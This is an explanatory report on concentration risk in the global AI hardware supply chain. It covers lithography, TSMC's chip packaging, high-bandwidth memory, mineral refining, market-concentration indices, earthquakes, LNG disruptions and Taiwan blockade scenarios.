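# Concentration risk in the global AI supply chain

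## What concentration risk is and how the AI supply chain fits together

Concentration risk is the risk that losing one supplier, country, site or route causes losses far beyond it. The term comes from banking, where a bank that has lent too much of its money to one borrower can fail when that borrower does. AI services face this risk because they run on physical equipment, and the world relies on one firm or one country for several steps in making that equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, does about 90 percent of the work of joining AI processors to their memory. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some specialised chips need.

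A part is a single point of failure when its loss stops the whole system because nothing can replace it in time. A chokepoint is a single point of failure that someone controls and can close deliberately, for instance by refusing export licences. One factory can be both, since either an earthquake or a government can stop it. In either case, users could lose AI continuity, which means that existing AI services keep running and new computing capacity keeps arriving during a disruption.

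Bank supervisors have worked on a similar problem for longer. They designate some suppliers that many banks depend on as critical third parties and oversee them directly. They run stress tests to calculate whether a bank or a whole system would survive a specified severe scenario, and compare the result with a pass mark. They also set concentration limits, which cap how much may depend on one counterparty, supplier or country.

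### The path of one accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor, such as an Nvidia GPU, built to train and run AI models. Nearly all are leading-edge chips, which require the most advanced manufacturing processes.

The supply chain begins with quartz. Smelters turn it into silicon metal, which wafer makers purify, grow into crystals and slice into thin discs. Refineries and gas plants supply other ingredients, including tungsten for the chip's internal contacts and helium for cooling wafers inside the machines. Nvidia or another designer lays out the processor with specialised software, most of which comes from three companies. A TSMC factory, usually in Taiwan, then builds billions of transistors on the wafer through hundreds of printing, etching and coating steps. ASML's machines print the finest layers of the design with extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV lithography). SK hynix, Samsung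 or Micron stacks memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which will sit beside the processor and feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into a working accelerator; TSMC's main method is called CoWoS. A data-centre operator installs the accelerator among thousands of others, powers it and cools it. A user's query reaches the data centre through fibre-optic cables, some on the seabed, and the accelerator computes the answer that is sent back.

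In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. An element is a distinct input, service or enabling condition, such as helium, chip design or data-centre capacity.

### How the concentration arose

Most of this chain arose through specialization. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) describe it as arising organically, because an organization that concentrates on one process gets better at it than a firm that attempts them all. The lead then widens with scale and learning, as a large plant spreads its fixed costs over more units and its engineers correct more mistakes. Economists call the second effect learning-by-doing, in which unit cost falls as cumulative output grows. Each buyer that picks the best supplier gives it more volume, which makes it better still for the next buyer. The resulting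 concentration comes from individually sensible purchases, without anyone deciding on it.

Minerals allow a check on this account, because their concentration could instead reflect where the ore is. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared reserves, mining and refining on one scale and found that mining is more concentrated than reserves for every mineral with reported reserves. Where refining figures exist, refining is more concentrated still. China holds 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves, but it mines 78 percent of the graphite and processes 93 percent. It holds 1.3 percent of cobalt reserves and refines 79 percent of the cobalt.

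Akimitsu argues that the pattern persists because newcomers are at a disadvantage. A new refinery needs a secure supply of ore and committed customers before anyone will finance it, and it competes with an incumbent that has already cut its costs through experience and can lower prices until the newcomer gives up. Producers elsewhere left one at a time, as Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan did in gallium when cheaper Chinese material arrived. The reserve figures show that people built this concentration, but not how much of it came from learning and how much from government policy. Two decades of Chinese investment in refining probably involved a good deal of both, so "emergent" describes the chip industry better than it describes the refineries.

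Few people can see the result. A cloud company knows who sells it servers but may not know who supplies gas to the factory that made their memory chips. Governments have a similar gap. Liu and Turobov examined 117 policy and regulatory documents from national governments, the European Union and the OECD, and found that a third of the 137 elements appear in none of them. Four elements, including public subsidy and standards bodies, account for about a third of all references. A ministry may track a material without naming it in a published strategy, so these counts measure public attention rather than knowledge. Even a buyer who sees the danger has a weak incentive to pay for a second supplier when much of the benefit goes to others.

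### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Take each supplier's share of the market in percent, square it, and add the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) gives large suppliers extra weight by squaring market shares. It is near 0 for a market of many small firms and reaches 10,000 (100²) for a market with a single supplier. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page, American competition authorities generally consider a market with an HHI above 1,800 highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

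High-bandwidth memory makes a convenient example because only three firms sell it. In Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK hynix has 57 percent of the market in the fourth quarter of 2025, Samsung 22 percent and Micron 21 percent. So:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

That is as concentrated as a market of 2.4 equal firms. The figure changes quickly: Counterpoint's shares for the second quarter of 2025 (64, 15 and 21 percent) give 4,762, and those for the second quarter of 2026 (50, 33 and 18, which add to 101 through rounding) give 3,913. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The South Korean journalist 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* that the investment bank Bernstein used regional export statistics to estimate Samsung's HBM revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion.

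Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for the main layers of the AI supply chain as of July 2026:

| Market or step | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (SK hynix) | 4,174 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
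| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Concentration is lowest at the end of the chain that users see. The markets for AI models and cloud services fall below the American threshold, while those for the physical inputs behind them score up to five times higher than it. Akimitsu points out that competition authorities have mostly studied the model layer, and that a merger review cannot create a second maker of lithography machines or control a foreign refinery.

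The numbers deserve some caution because they come from one author's working paper, although the data and code are public. The model figure comes from a single platform, OpenRouter, which routes developers' queries to many models, so it excludes people who use a chatbot through its maker's own app. Several chip-industry shares are analysts' estimates. Leading-edge chip fabrication has no index of its own, and the 92 percent share that Akimitsu gives for Taiwan is based on a 2021 report.

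Where a source groups the small suppliers together, Akimitsu leaves out the squares of their shares, so the index is a lower bound. The 8,100 for packaging, for example, is just the square of the leading supplier's 90 percent share. Even a single rival holding all of the remaining 10 percent would add only 100 points. Errors of that size would not change the broad ordering, in which packaging scores roughly six times as high as cloud services.

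How a market is defined has a larger effect. *Concentration risks in the global AI supply chain* (2026), by the credit insurer Atradius, sorts a World Trade Organization list of about 100 product codes into raw materials, intermediate inputs and equipment. In each group the 15 largest exporters hold 85 to 90 percent, and the share rises slightly toward the more sophisticated goods, the opposite of Akimitsu's gradient. North America and Europe together supply 55 percent of the raw materials. The two results are compatible because palladium, silicones and industrial ethers make up so much of Atradius's raw-materials group that a small market like gallium barely affects the totals. Akimitsu's narrow market definitions are better for judging what happens after a supply is lost, because a manufacturer that has run out of gallium cannot use silicone instead.

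### What the index leaves out

Akimitsu's table mixes companies and countries. TSMC is one firm, while "China" in graphite may stand for many competing refineries. A change in export rules can cut off supply from all of them at once, while a fire cannot. The same market can therefore score low for one kind of event and high for another. In Akimitsu's figures for frontier models, the index was around 490 in 2025 when counted by developer and had passed 5,500 by 2026 when counted by the developer's country, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

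Company sales shares also don't show where firms are headquartered or where they produce, which can be different countries. Liu and Turobov found Swiss-headquartered companies in nine of the 137 elements of the AI supply chain, but production on Swiss territory in only one. For Vietnam, they found companies in one element and production in four. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are South Korean, and Bernstein could estimate their revenue from the exports of three of the country's provinces: South Chungcheong, where Samsung packages its HBM, and North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi, where SK hynix produces. Counting the two firms as one Korean source changes the calculation in the worked example to 79² + 21² = 6,682.

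Concentration risk also comes from common dependencies, the inputs or sites on which apparently separate suppliers all rely, so that they fail together. Most of the large clouds and the dozen companies in the model market, for example, use accelerators packaged by TSMC. A customer can move to another model developer if its current one goes bankrupt, but switching between companies that rely on these accelerators does not protect it from a packaging shortage.

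Suppose three suppliers each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But if all three depend on a part from the same plant, and that plant has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing all three is at least one in a hundred. The suppliers' market shares are the same in both cases, so the HHI is too.

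The index also doesn't account for how long it would take to replace a supplier. A sole supplier scores 10,000 whether a competitor could copy its product in a month, which makes it only an inconvenience, or nobody could replace it within ten years.

### Why a cheap input can stop an expensive product

One might expect a monopoly to do its damage through high prices. For most of the materials in an accelerator this is wrong, and Akimitsu uses a standard result from the theory of costs to show why. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of one input, and x the amount of that input in each unit. The input's share of the cost is θ = px / C, and

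∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

A 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's unit cost by 1 percent multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If memory makes up 20 percent of a server's cost, a 10 percent rise in the price of memory raises the server's cost by 2 percent. If a gas makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, the same 10 percent rise adds 0.01 percent, and even a price ten times as high adds only 0.9 percent.

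Trade figures suggest that raw materials typically make up a small share of costs. Atradius estimates that countries exported $3.1 trillion of AI-enabling goods in 2024, of which raw materials and processed chemicals accounted for $48 billion, or about 1.5 percent. Export values are only a rough stand-in for cost shares, and the total includes laptops and other general electronics. Akimitsu describes gallium's share of the cost of a finished chip as negligible.

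A manufacturer that cannot get a necessary input cannot make its product, however small the input's share of costs. In a partial shortage, a chipmaker that spends a thousandth of its costs on a gas can outbid almost every other user, so the others go short first. Chip production is in danger when the shortfall exceeds what other users could give up, or when a government bans the sale and the chipmaker cannot buy the gas at any price.

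Ordinary computer memory (DRAM, of which HBM is a stacked form) was the contrasting case in 2026, because its price rose enough to add substantially to the cost of a server. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports Counterpoint's finding that third-quarter DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher than a year before, while the amount of memory shipped grew by about 4 percent. The average price per bit had thus risen to about four and a half times its level a year earlier. That would raise the total cost of the server in the example above, where memory is a fifth of the cost, by 70 percent. Yet Counterpoint's analyst said that buyers were focusing on securing supply rather than bargaining, so availability can matter more than price even for an expensive part.

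Electricity falls between the two. It is the largest single expense in operating a model, so its price affects the operator, but it is a small part of the total cost once hardware is included.

### Stock, flow and the length of a disruption

Losing a supplier can affect the installed computing capacity (the stock) or the new capacity that arrives each month (the flow). The stock at the end of a month equals the stock at the beginning, plus deliveries, minus machines that broke or went out of service.

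Suppose a cloud company has 100 units of capacity, receives 5 a month and retires 1 a month. After six normal months it has 124. If deliveries stop for those six months but retirements continue, it has 94. Existing customers would hardly notice the drop from 100 to 94, but customers who had contracted for the extra capacity would not get it. In an industry that plans on growth, most of the harm from losing a chip factory would probably be higher prices, rationing and postponed projects, at least in the first months, while today's services kept running.

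A power failure has the opposite effect, taking the stock in one building out of use within moments without affecting deliveries. A broken subsea cable leaves both stock and flow intact, but people on the far side of it may still lose the service. An interruption in the supply of lithography machines has a less direct effect than a stoppage at chip factories, because the factories can keep printing with the machines they own. It first stops growth in the number of chips they can make.

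The damage from any of these losses depends on two durations. Time to recover is how long a lost supplier, site or route takes to return to full output or be replaced. Time to survive is how long users can carry on after the loss by using stocks, recycling and substitutes. Production continues uninterrupted if time to survive is longer than time to recover. Otherwise, the shortage lasts for the difference between the two.

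Suppose a factory stores enough of a gas to last 60 days. If recycling and substitutes can cover half its needs, the stored gas lasts 120 days. If the supplier needs 200 days to return, the factory has a shortage of 80 days, during which it runs at half its normal output. Doubling the storage would raise the survival time to 240 days and prevent the shortage. If the gas is a tiny share of the factory's costs, the extra gas itself would be cheap, though some materials are hard to store. Further down the chain, stocks of finished chips and servers add more survival time before users are affected.

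Recovery times vary far more than market shares do. Akimitsu cites estimates that a new mine takes a decade or more from discovery to first production, and that construction alone takes four to five years at a known deposit. Even an established producer can need months to introduce a new product, because customers must test and approve it. 권 cites a report by the research firm TrendForce that problems with data signals in SK hynix's HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, delayed customers' approval, pushed full production into the third quarter of 2026 and led the company to switch some of its capacity to ordinary memory. A rival's spare capacity is therefore less useful in an emergency than it appears, unless the buyer has already approved the rival's part.

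### A map of the links

Market shares describe one step of the chain at a time. Seeing how organizations depend on each other across steps requires data on the links between them, and Cen and colleagues published a large map of these links in November 2026. They started from 36 model developers, including OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Nvidia. For each developer and each month from November 2022 onward, they searched Google for its name combined with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "acquisition", and collected the text of the resulting pages. They ran a language model over every document twice to extract pairs of organizations, the type of relationship between them, and which was the supplier and which the recipient. More than 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 organizations. After the team removed organizations with fewer than three entries and filtered out unclear links, 4,520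 organizations and 37,472 links remained.

The extraction seems fairly reliable. Of 50 relationships the team sampled to check by hand, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that could no longer be checked.

Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI have the most connections, but the order changes when Cen and colleagues rank organizations by how far upstream they are, using a score called SpringRank. The method treats each supply link as a spring that pulls the supplier toward a position one level above its customer. An organization's score is the height at which it settles when all the springs pull at once. TSMC scores highest, at 1.60, ahead of the chip company Groq at 1.41 and the data-centre firm Crusoe at 1.25. Government and corporate buyers are at the bottom. TSMC ranks first because of the direction of its links rather than their number. It supplies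 chip designers, which supply clouds, which supply model developers, and few of the recorded links run toward it. In a separate count of ties between different clusters of the hardware network, Nvidia has 165 and TSMC only 27, in eighth place, so counting connections alone would make TSMC look like a secondary company.

Cen and colleagues calculated an HHI of only about 540 on the 10,000-point scale for computing hardware. This is compatible with the 8,100 for packaging because they calculated shares by counting reported relationships, so a press release about a small pilot project counts as much as a contract for a year's output of chips. They expect that weighting by revenue would give a higher figure.

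The map covers fewer companies the further they are from the model developers, where the searches began. ASML sells TSMC machines it cannot do without and should rank above it, yet ASML is missing from the top of the list. This is probably because only organizations with at least 50 recorded links were eligible, and English-language news about AI companies seldom mentions who equips chip factories. ASML does appear among the paper's examples of close ties, but as an investor that put €1.3 billion into the French model developer Mistral. TSMC is therefore the furthest upstream of the companies that such news mentions often, and the map leaves out most of TSMC's own suppliers.

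## Taiwan's chip factories and the packaging of AI chips

TSMC opened in 1987 in Hsinchu, in northern Taiwan, as a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies. It sells no chips under its own name, so Nvidia, AMD and Apple can share their designs with it without helping a competitor. Only Samsung and Intel still compete with TSMC in making the most advanced chips, and neither has won much of the accelerator business.

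Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length, such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometers, but these names no longer match the size of anything on the chip. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area.

### Why the work gathered at TSMC

Much of TSMC's lead comes from yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In the simplest model, a chip of area A (in square centimetres), made in a factory that leaves an average of D fatal defects per square centimetre, works with probability

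Y = e^(−A × D)

The largest AI processors cover about 8 square centimetres. If defects are scattered randomly, 45 percent of these chips work at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. At 0.05, 67 percent work, so the factory gets almost 50 percent more working chips from the same wafers, machines and staff. Real yields are higher than this calculation gives, because designers add spare circuits and sell some chips with the faulty parts switched off, but defects still reduce yields most for large chips. Engineers find the causes of defects by examining wafers, so they learn fastest at the factory with the most orders.

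The same learning explains why the work stays in Taiwan. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the company reserves its Taiwanese land for the newest process because production has to work closely with research and development while output is rising. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometer chips at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in late 2025. Factories abroad get a process later, after engineers in Taiwan have removed most of the defects.

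Cost keeps other firms out. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) put capital spending for the year at $60 billion to $64 billion, about a third of the revenue the company now expects. TSMC also added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona to pay for what Wei described as four or more factories, or up to $25 billion each. The machines lose value even when idle, so only a company with enough customers to fill such a factory can afford one. GlobalFoundries, then one of TSMC's larger rivals, stopped developing its 7-nanometer process in 2018 because it could not justify the expense.

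A chip design is also tied to the process it was drawn for. Engineers assemble it from a library of small circuits that the foundry has tested, and follow the foundry's rules on the width and spacing of every wire. Samsung's library and rules are different, so a customer that moves there from TSMC has to redo the physical layout, make test chips and wait for yields to rise. Moving to TSMC's next process can be much easier. TSMC designed the rules for A13, due in 2029, to be compatible with those for A14, due in 2028.

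Wei told analysts that switching chipmakers takes about five years. He has an interest in making a switch sound hard, and his figure includes time to develop the technology and build capacity. A customer moving to a process that Samsung or Intel already runs could skip some of that work. The rest would probably still take years, much longer than customers' stocks of chips would last.

### How old the 92 percent figure is

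The most quoted number about Taiwan is its 92 percent share of capacity for leading-edge logic chips, which process data rather than store it as memory chips do. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association published the figure in April 2021, using 2019 data on processes below 10 nanometers. The data are about seven years old and predate the 5-nanometer process, which TSMC brought into volume production in 2020, and all newer processes.

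The same two organizations published a successor in May 2024. They estimated that Taiwan had 69 percent of capacity below 10 nanometers in 2022 and South Korea had the other 31 percent, and they projected that Taiwan would have 47 percent in 2032. Samsung's growth accounts for some of the drop from 92 percent to 69 percent, and differences in counting may account for some too. The 69 percent figure is the newer one for national capacity, but it is four years old and covers too many kinds of chip to describe AI accelerators well.

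TSMC's accounts provide more recent but partial evidence. The journalist 张 reports in *台积电法说会* that 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer chips brought in 41 percent of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC made all of these chips in Taiwan, since its first 3-nanometer factory abroad does not start production until 2027. Samsung and Intel have comparable processes but much smaller foundry businesses. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC at about 70 percent of all foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and Samsung at about 7 percent. Taiwan's share of the chips in new accelerators is probably closer to 92 percent than to 69 percent, even though the evidence for the 92 percent figure is out of date.

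Akimitsu's figure of 90 percent for TSMC's share of advanced packaging is a 2025 estimate by TrendForce. An economist at Atradius gives roughly the same number in GTR's *Highly concentrated trade flows pose growing risks to AI supply chain*, but he may be using the same estimate, so his figure adds little support. TSMC outsources some of the later packaging steps to ASE, another Taiwanese company, so Taiwan's share would be at least as high as TSMC's.

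### Packaging an accelerator, step by step

An Nvidia B300, one of the main accelerators of 2026, contains two processor chips and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Ordinary circuit boards cannot carry enough wires between them. A single stack of HBM3E, the type in the B300, needs 1,024 data connections, and HBM4 needs 2,048. TSMC's solution is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", which works as follows:

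1. A memory maker grinds its memory chips thin, makes vertical connections through them and stacks a dozen on top of a base chip that manages the traffic.
2. TSMC tests the processors while they are still on their wafer, cuts them apart and discards the bad ones.
3. On another wafer, TSMC prepares interposers, thin layers with wiring much finer than a circuit board's. Some versions are silicon throughout, while others set small silicon bridges in resin.
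4. Machines place the processors and memory stacks side by side on the interposer wafer and melt tiny solder bumps to connect them. Resin fills the gaps.
5. TSMC or a subcontractor cuts up the interposer wafer and mounts each piece on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that spreads the connections out far enough for the server's main board.
6. The package receives a lid to carry heat away, and testers check the finished accelerator before it goes to a server maker.

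A mistake late in this sequence is expensive because it can waste the working processors and memory already in the package. If each of the ten main parts has a 99.5 percent chance of being attached correctly, the chance that all ten are is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95 percent, so about one package in twenty fails. A new packaging supplier has to learn the process on parts that are already worth thousands of dollars.

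Packages are also growing, which uses up capacity even when the number of accelerators stays the same. A lithography machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, at once. According to 张, TSMC already produces packages five times that size and is developing versions nine and fourteen times as large. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so even if no space were wasted at the round edge, it would hold at most 16 interposers of the current size or five of the largest. TSMC is working on a method called CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel and should waste less space. In July, Wei expected the company's alternative to CoWoS to be ready for production in about a year.

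### Where separate suppliers meet

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three companies that make HBM, send most of their stacks for AI accelerators to TSMC's packaging lines, where they are joined to processors designed by Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and others. Switching to another memory or accelerator supplier therefore usually doesn't remove a buyer's dependence on TSMC. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that Nvidia would use about 60 percent of the world's CoWoS wafers in 2026, Broadcom 15 percent and AMD 11 percent. Broadcom's share includes Google's own accelerators, which many customers regard as the main alternative to Nvidia's, so a stoppage at TSMC's packaging lines would halt production of both.

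Dependence on TSMC starts before packaging. Wei told analysts that graphics processors, central processors and custom accelerators all use the same TSMC technologies, and that the company divides its wafers among them. TSMC also lists the base chips of HBM stacks among its 3-nanometer products. Some memory makers therefore need base chips from TSMC to finish their HBM stacks before they can send them to TSMC for packaging.

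The substrate adds two more shared dependencies, both Japanese. Its core is a sheet of resin reinforced with woven glass. Manufacturers press thin layers of insulating film onto both sides and form copper wiring between the layers. By most industry estimates, Ajinomoto Build-up Film, made by a subsidiary of the food company Ajinomoto, has more than 95 percent of the market for this film. That would mean a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index above 9,000, higher than the score for packaging.

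The glass must expand very little when heated, because a large package bends as it heats up, which can crack its connections. Nittobo, a Japanese company, weaves cloth from a low-expansion glass called T-glass, which it melts mainly in Fukushima. Estimates put its share of the market at around 90 percent. Competitors in Taiwan and China make similar cloth, but substrate makers and chip designers have to test it in their products before adopting it, because a failure would appear only after the expensive parts were in place.

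Intel offers an alternative to CoWoS called EMIB-T, which puts small silicon bridges inside the substrate and needs no separate interposer. Wei said in July that he welcomed it, since customers who package elsewhere can still buy TSMC's processors. EMIB-T reduces dependence on TSMC's packaging lines. But it needs a large, complicated substrate that uses the same film and kind of glass cloth as CoWoS, so a shortage at Ajinomoto or Nittobo would affect both methods.

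### The shortage of 2026

In 2026 demand exceeded supply at almost all of these steps. TSMC said that packaging capacity was tight enough to limit its customers' growth. When an analyst suggested that demand for 3-nanometer and newer chips was 30 to 50 percent above what the company could supply, Wei gave no number but called the gap very big. Testing machines were also in short supply, as were the chips that regulate power inside AI servers. TSMC makes these chips with decades-old processes.

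SK hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already taken its memory production for 2026, and Micron said two months later that it had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM. Making more HBM reduces the supply of standard memory because, according to Micron, HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit. This helps explain why the average price of a bit of memory more than quadrupled in a year.

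Memory makers and TSMC set prices very differently. Wei joked that he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86 percent; TSMC's was 67.7 percent. He said TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it. Accelerator buyers therefore paid scarcity prices for memory but mostly had to wait for an allocation of TSMC's wafers and packaging. Wccftech, a technology news site, reported that HBM4 could make up 29 percent of the cost of each rack of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, and that Nvidia was cutting the amount of memory in response. Nittobo also raised its glass cloth prices by about 20 percent in 2025.

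New supply takes one to five years to arrive, depending on what the supplier already has in place. Nittobo's next large increase in T-glass output is due in 2027. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and expects volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. TSMC can move this quickly because it already runs the process on the same site. Its first Arizona factory took about four and a half years from announcement to production.

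Shortages also keep stocks low. Kyle Kong, an underwriter at Atradius, told GTR that inventories of AI chips and HBM are generally limited. TSMC tries to prevent stockpiling by checking the buildings, power supplies and racks of its customers' customers. That is sensible for a company afraid of building too many factories, but it leaves data centres with few spare accelerators to install if production stops. TSMC's own inventory was worth 82 days of sales costs in the third quarter, but much of that is probably unfinished wafers inside the factories, which could be destroyed by a disaster that stopped production.

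### Two earthquakes

On April 3, 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, struck off the east coast near Hualien. TSMC evacuated some of its factories. It later told investors that more than 70 percent of its machines were running again within ten hours, and all of them by the end of the third day. The factories kept power and suffered no structural damage, and the lithography machines were unharmed. TSMC scrapped some wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter. It estimated the loss at about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million) after insurance, less than half a percent of the quarter's revenue.

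The earthquake of January 21, 2025 was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but cost more. It struck near Chiayi, much closer to TSMC's large factories in Tainan, and aftershocks followed. TSMC estimated a loss of NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million) after insurance, or about 0.6 percent of that quarter's revenue. The company warned that revenue would be near the lower end of its forecast, but it still met the forecast.

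Both figures come from the company and exclude what insurers paid, so they understate the physical damage. They still suggest that a strong earthquake disrupts machines for days and output for weeks. The difference between the two figures also shows that distance matters more than magnitude alone, and neither epicentre was close to Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters and research centre. An earthquake that cut the power for a week or knocked lithography machines out of alignment would be more serious, and two mild results are little evidence of how likely that is.

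### Gas and the closure of Hormuz

Chip factories run day and night and can lose wafers in a power cut of less than a second. Their electricity depends on imported fuel. Gas-fired plants generated about 42 percent of Taiwan's power in 2024, and the island shut its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. Almost all the gas arrives by ship as liquefied natural gas (LNG). The law required importers to hold enough for 11 days in 2025, rising to 14 days in 2027. Taiwan has several weeks' worth of coal because coal is easier to store.

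Before 2026, between a quarter and a third of Taiwan's LNG came from Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, Qatari shipments through the strait nearly stopped. The Straits Times' *A $9.4 billion fuel bill sees developing Asian nations sour on LNG* (2026) describes this as a loss of a fifth of the world's supply. Taiwan's stored LNG would last 11 days if all deliveries stopped, but 33 days if only a third did, so the government had about a month to find other sellers.

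In April TSMC told investors that Taiwan's government had secured enough LNG through at least May and was looking for more, and that it expected no disruption in the near term. TSMC also had safety stocks of helium and other gases. *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June the state oil company CPC still hoped to receive Qatari cargoes from early September if the Strait of Hormuz reopened. By late July the conflict had spread to the Red Sea. *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the government brought its winter fuel planning forward, while domestic supply remained stable.

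Qatar's LNG supply had not recovered by the end of September. In early October, Japan's JERA expected the disruption to last into winter (The National, *World's top LNG buyer sees Qatar supply disruption persisting into winter*, 2026). For Taiwan, the main effect was a higher fuel bill. The state electricity company, Taipower, expected to pay at least NT$120 billion ($3.77 billion) more for fuel over the year (Focus Taiwan, *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026*, 2026). That is about a week of TSMC's revenue. Poorer Asian countries had to compete for the same cargoes and found it much harder to pay.

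The episode is good evidence of how Taiwan would cope with losing one gas supplier, even a very large one. Taiwan's small tanks had to last only until ships came from elsewhere, and it could afford to outbid other buyers. In a blockade, ships could not reach the port even if gas were for sale, so the episode is poor evidence of how Taiwan would cope with one.

### Blockade and war

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan for a July 2025 report. It calculated that without imports, Taiwan would run out of natural gas in about ten days and coal in about seven weeks. The government could give chip factories priority for power, since TSMC uses only about a tenth of the island's electricity. But the factories also need imported chemicals and spare parts, and planes to carry the finished chips out. The severity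 of a blockade would depend on how many convoys or flights got through, and on whether other countries were willing to protect them.

Estimates of the economic damage run to trillions of dollars, but they measure different things. The consultancy Rhodium Group estimated in December 2022 that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Rhodium assumed that Taiwan's trade with the rest of the world would stop, and left out sanctions and any military response. The largest part, up to $1.6 trillion a year, was the revenue of companies that could not get Taiwanese chips for their products. The amount at risk is larger than the amount that would be lost, because some of those companies would find substitutes or sell from stock.

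In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a year-long blockade of Taiwan would reduce world output by 5 percent in the first year, and that a war drawing in the United States would reduce it by about 10 percent, or $10 trillion. In the war scenario, Taiwan's chip exports ended, trade between China and the American side collapsed, and financial markets fell. Only some of the $10 trillion loss is therefore due to chips, and a second source of chips would not prevent the rest.

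Neither estimate accounts for the growth of the AI industry since then. TSMC's revenue was about $76 billion in 2022 and should reach about $176 billion in 2026. However, a blockade would at first cut off new capacity rather than the AI services already running. The Atradius economist told GTR that a disruption in packaging or HBM would take longer to appear than one in ordinary car chips, but would be more severe, and the lost supply would be harder to replace.

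An earthquake and a blockade differ mainly in how long they would stop production. TSMC took three days to restart its machines after the 2024 earthquake. After a blockade, intact factories might restart within weeks or months, though nobody has tried to restart them after a long shutdown. If a war destroyed the factories, replacing them would take years and require new machines from ASML and engineers who may no longer be available.

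China and Taiwan would lose heavily too. AI-related goods make up 65 percent of Taiwan's exports, according to Atradius. These losses are a reason for restraint, but a government that goes to war over territory may not decide on economic grounds, so the chip industry may not protect the island as some people believe.

### Arizona as a backup

TSMC's factories near Phoenix are the most advanced attempt to make its chips somewhere else. By late 2026 one of them was producing.

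| Site in Arizona | Process or work | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first factory | 4-nanometer | In production since late 2024 |
| TSMC's second factory | 3-nanometer | Built; machines moving in; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC's third factory | 2-nanometer and newer | Machines due in September 2027 |
| TSMC's fourth factory | 2-nanometer and newer | Site preparation |
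| TSMC's packaging plants | CoWoS and related methods | Two planned |
| Amkor's campus | Packaging and testing | Under construction; production expected in early 2028 |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for the third and fourth factories. The dates for the second factory come from the October call that 张 reports, which moved production slightly earlier.

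TSMC's output in Arizona is still small. In 2020, the company planned for its first factory there to make 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. At that rate, Arizona would account for about 1.4 percent of TSMC's total capacity of about 17 million wafers a year. Its share of leading-edge wafers is higher, since the total includes many older processes, but is probably still below 10 percent.

TSMC's Arizona site has the 4-nanometer process used for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including those in the B300. Their successor, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometer process that Arizona will not run in volume until the second half of 2027. Arizona will probably continue to lag behind Taiwan, because TSMC usually starts each new process near its researchers there.

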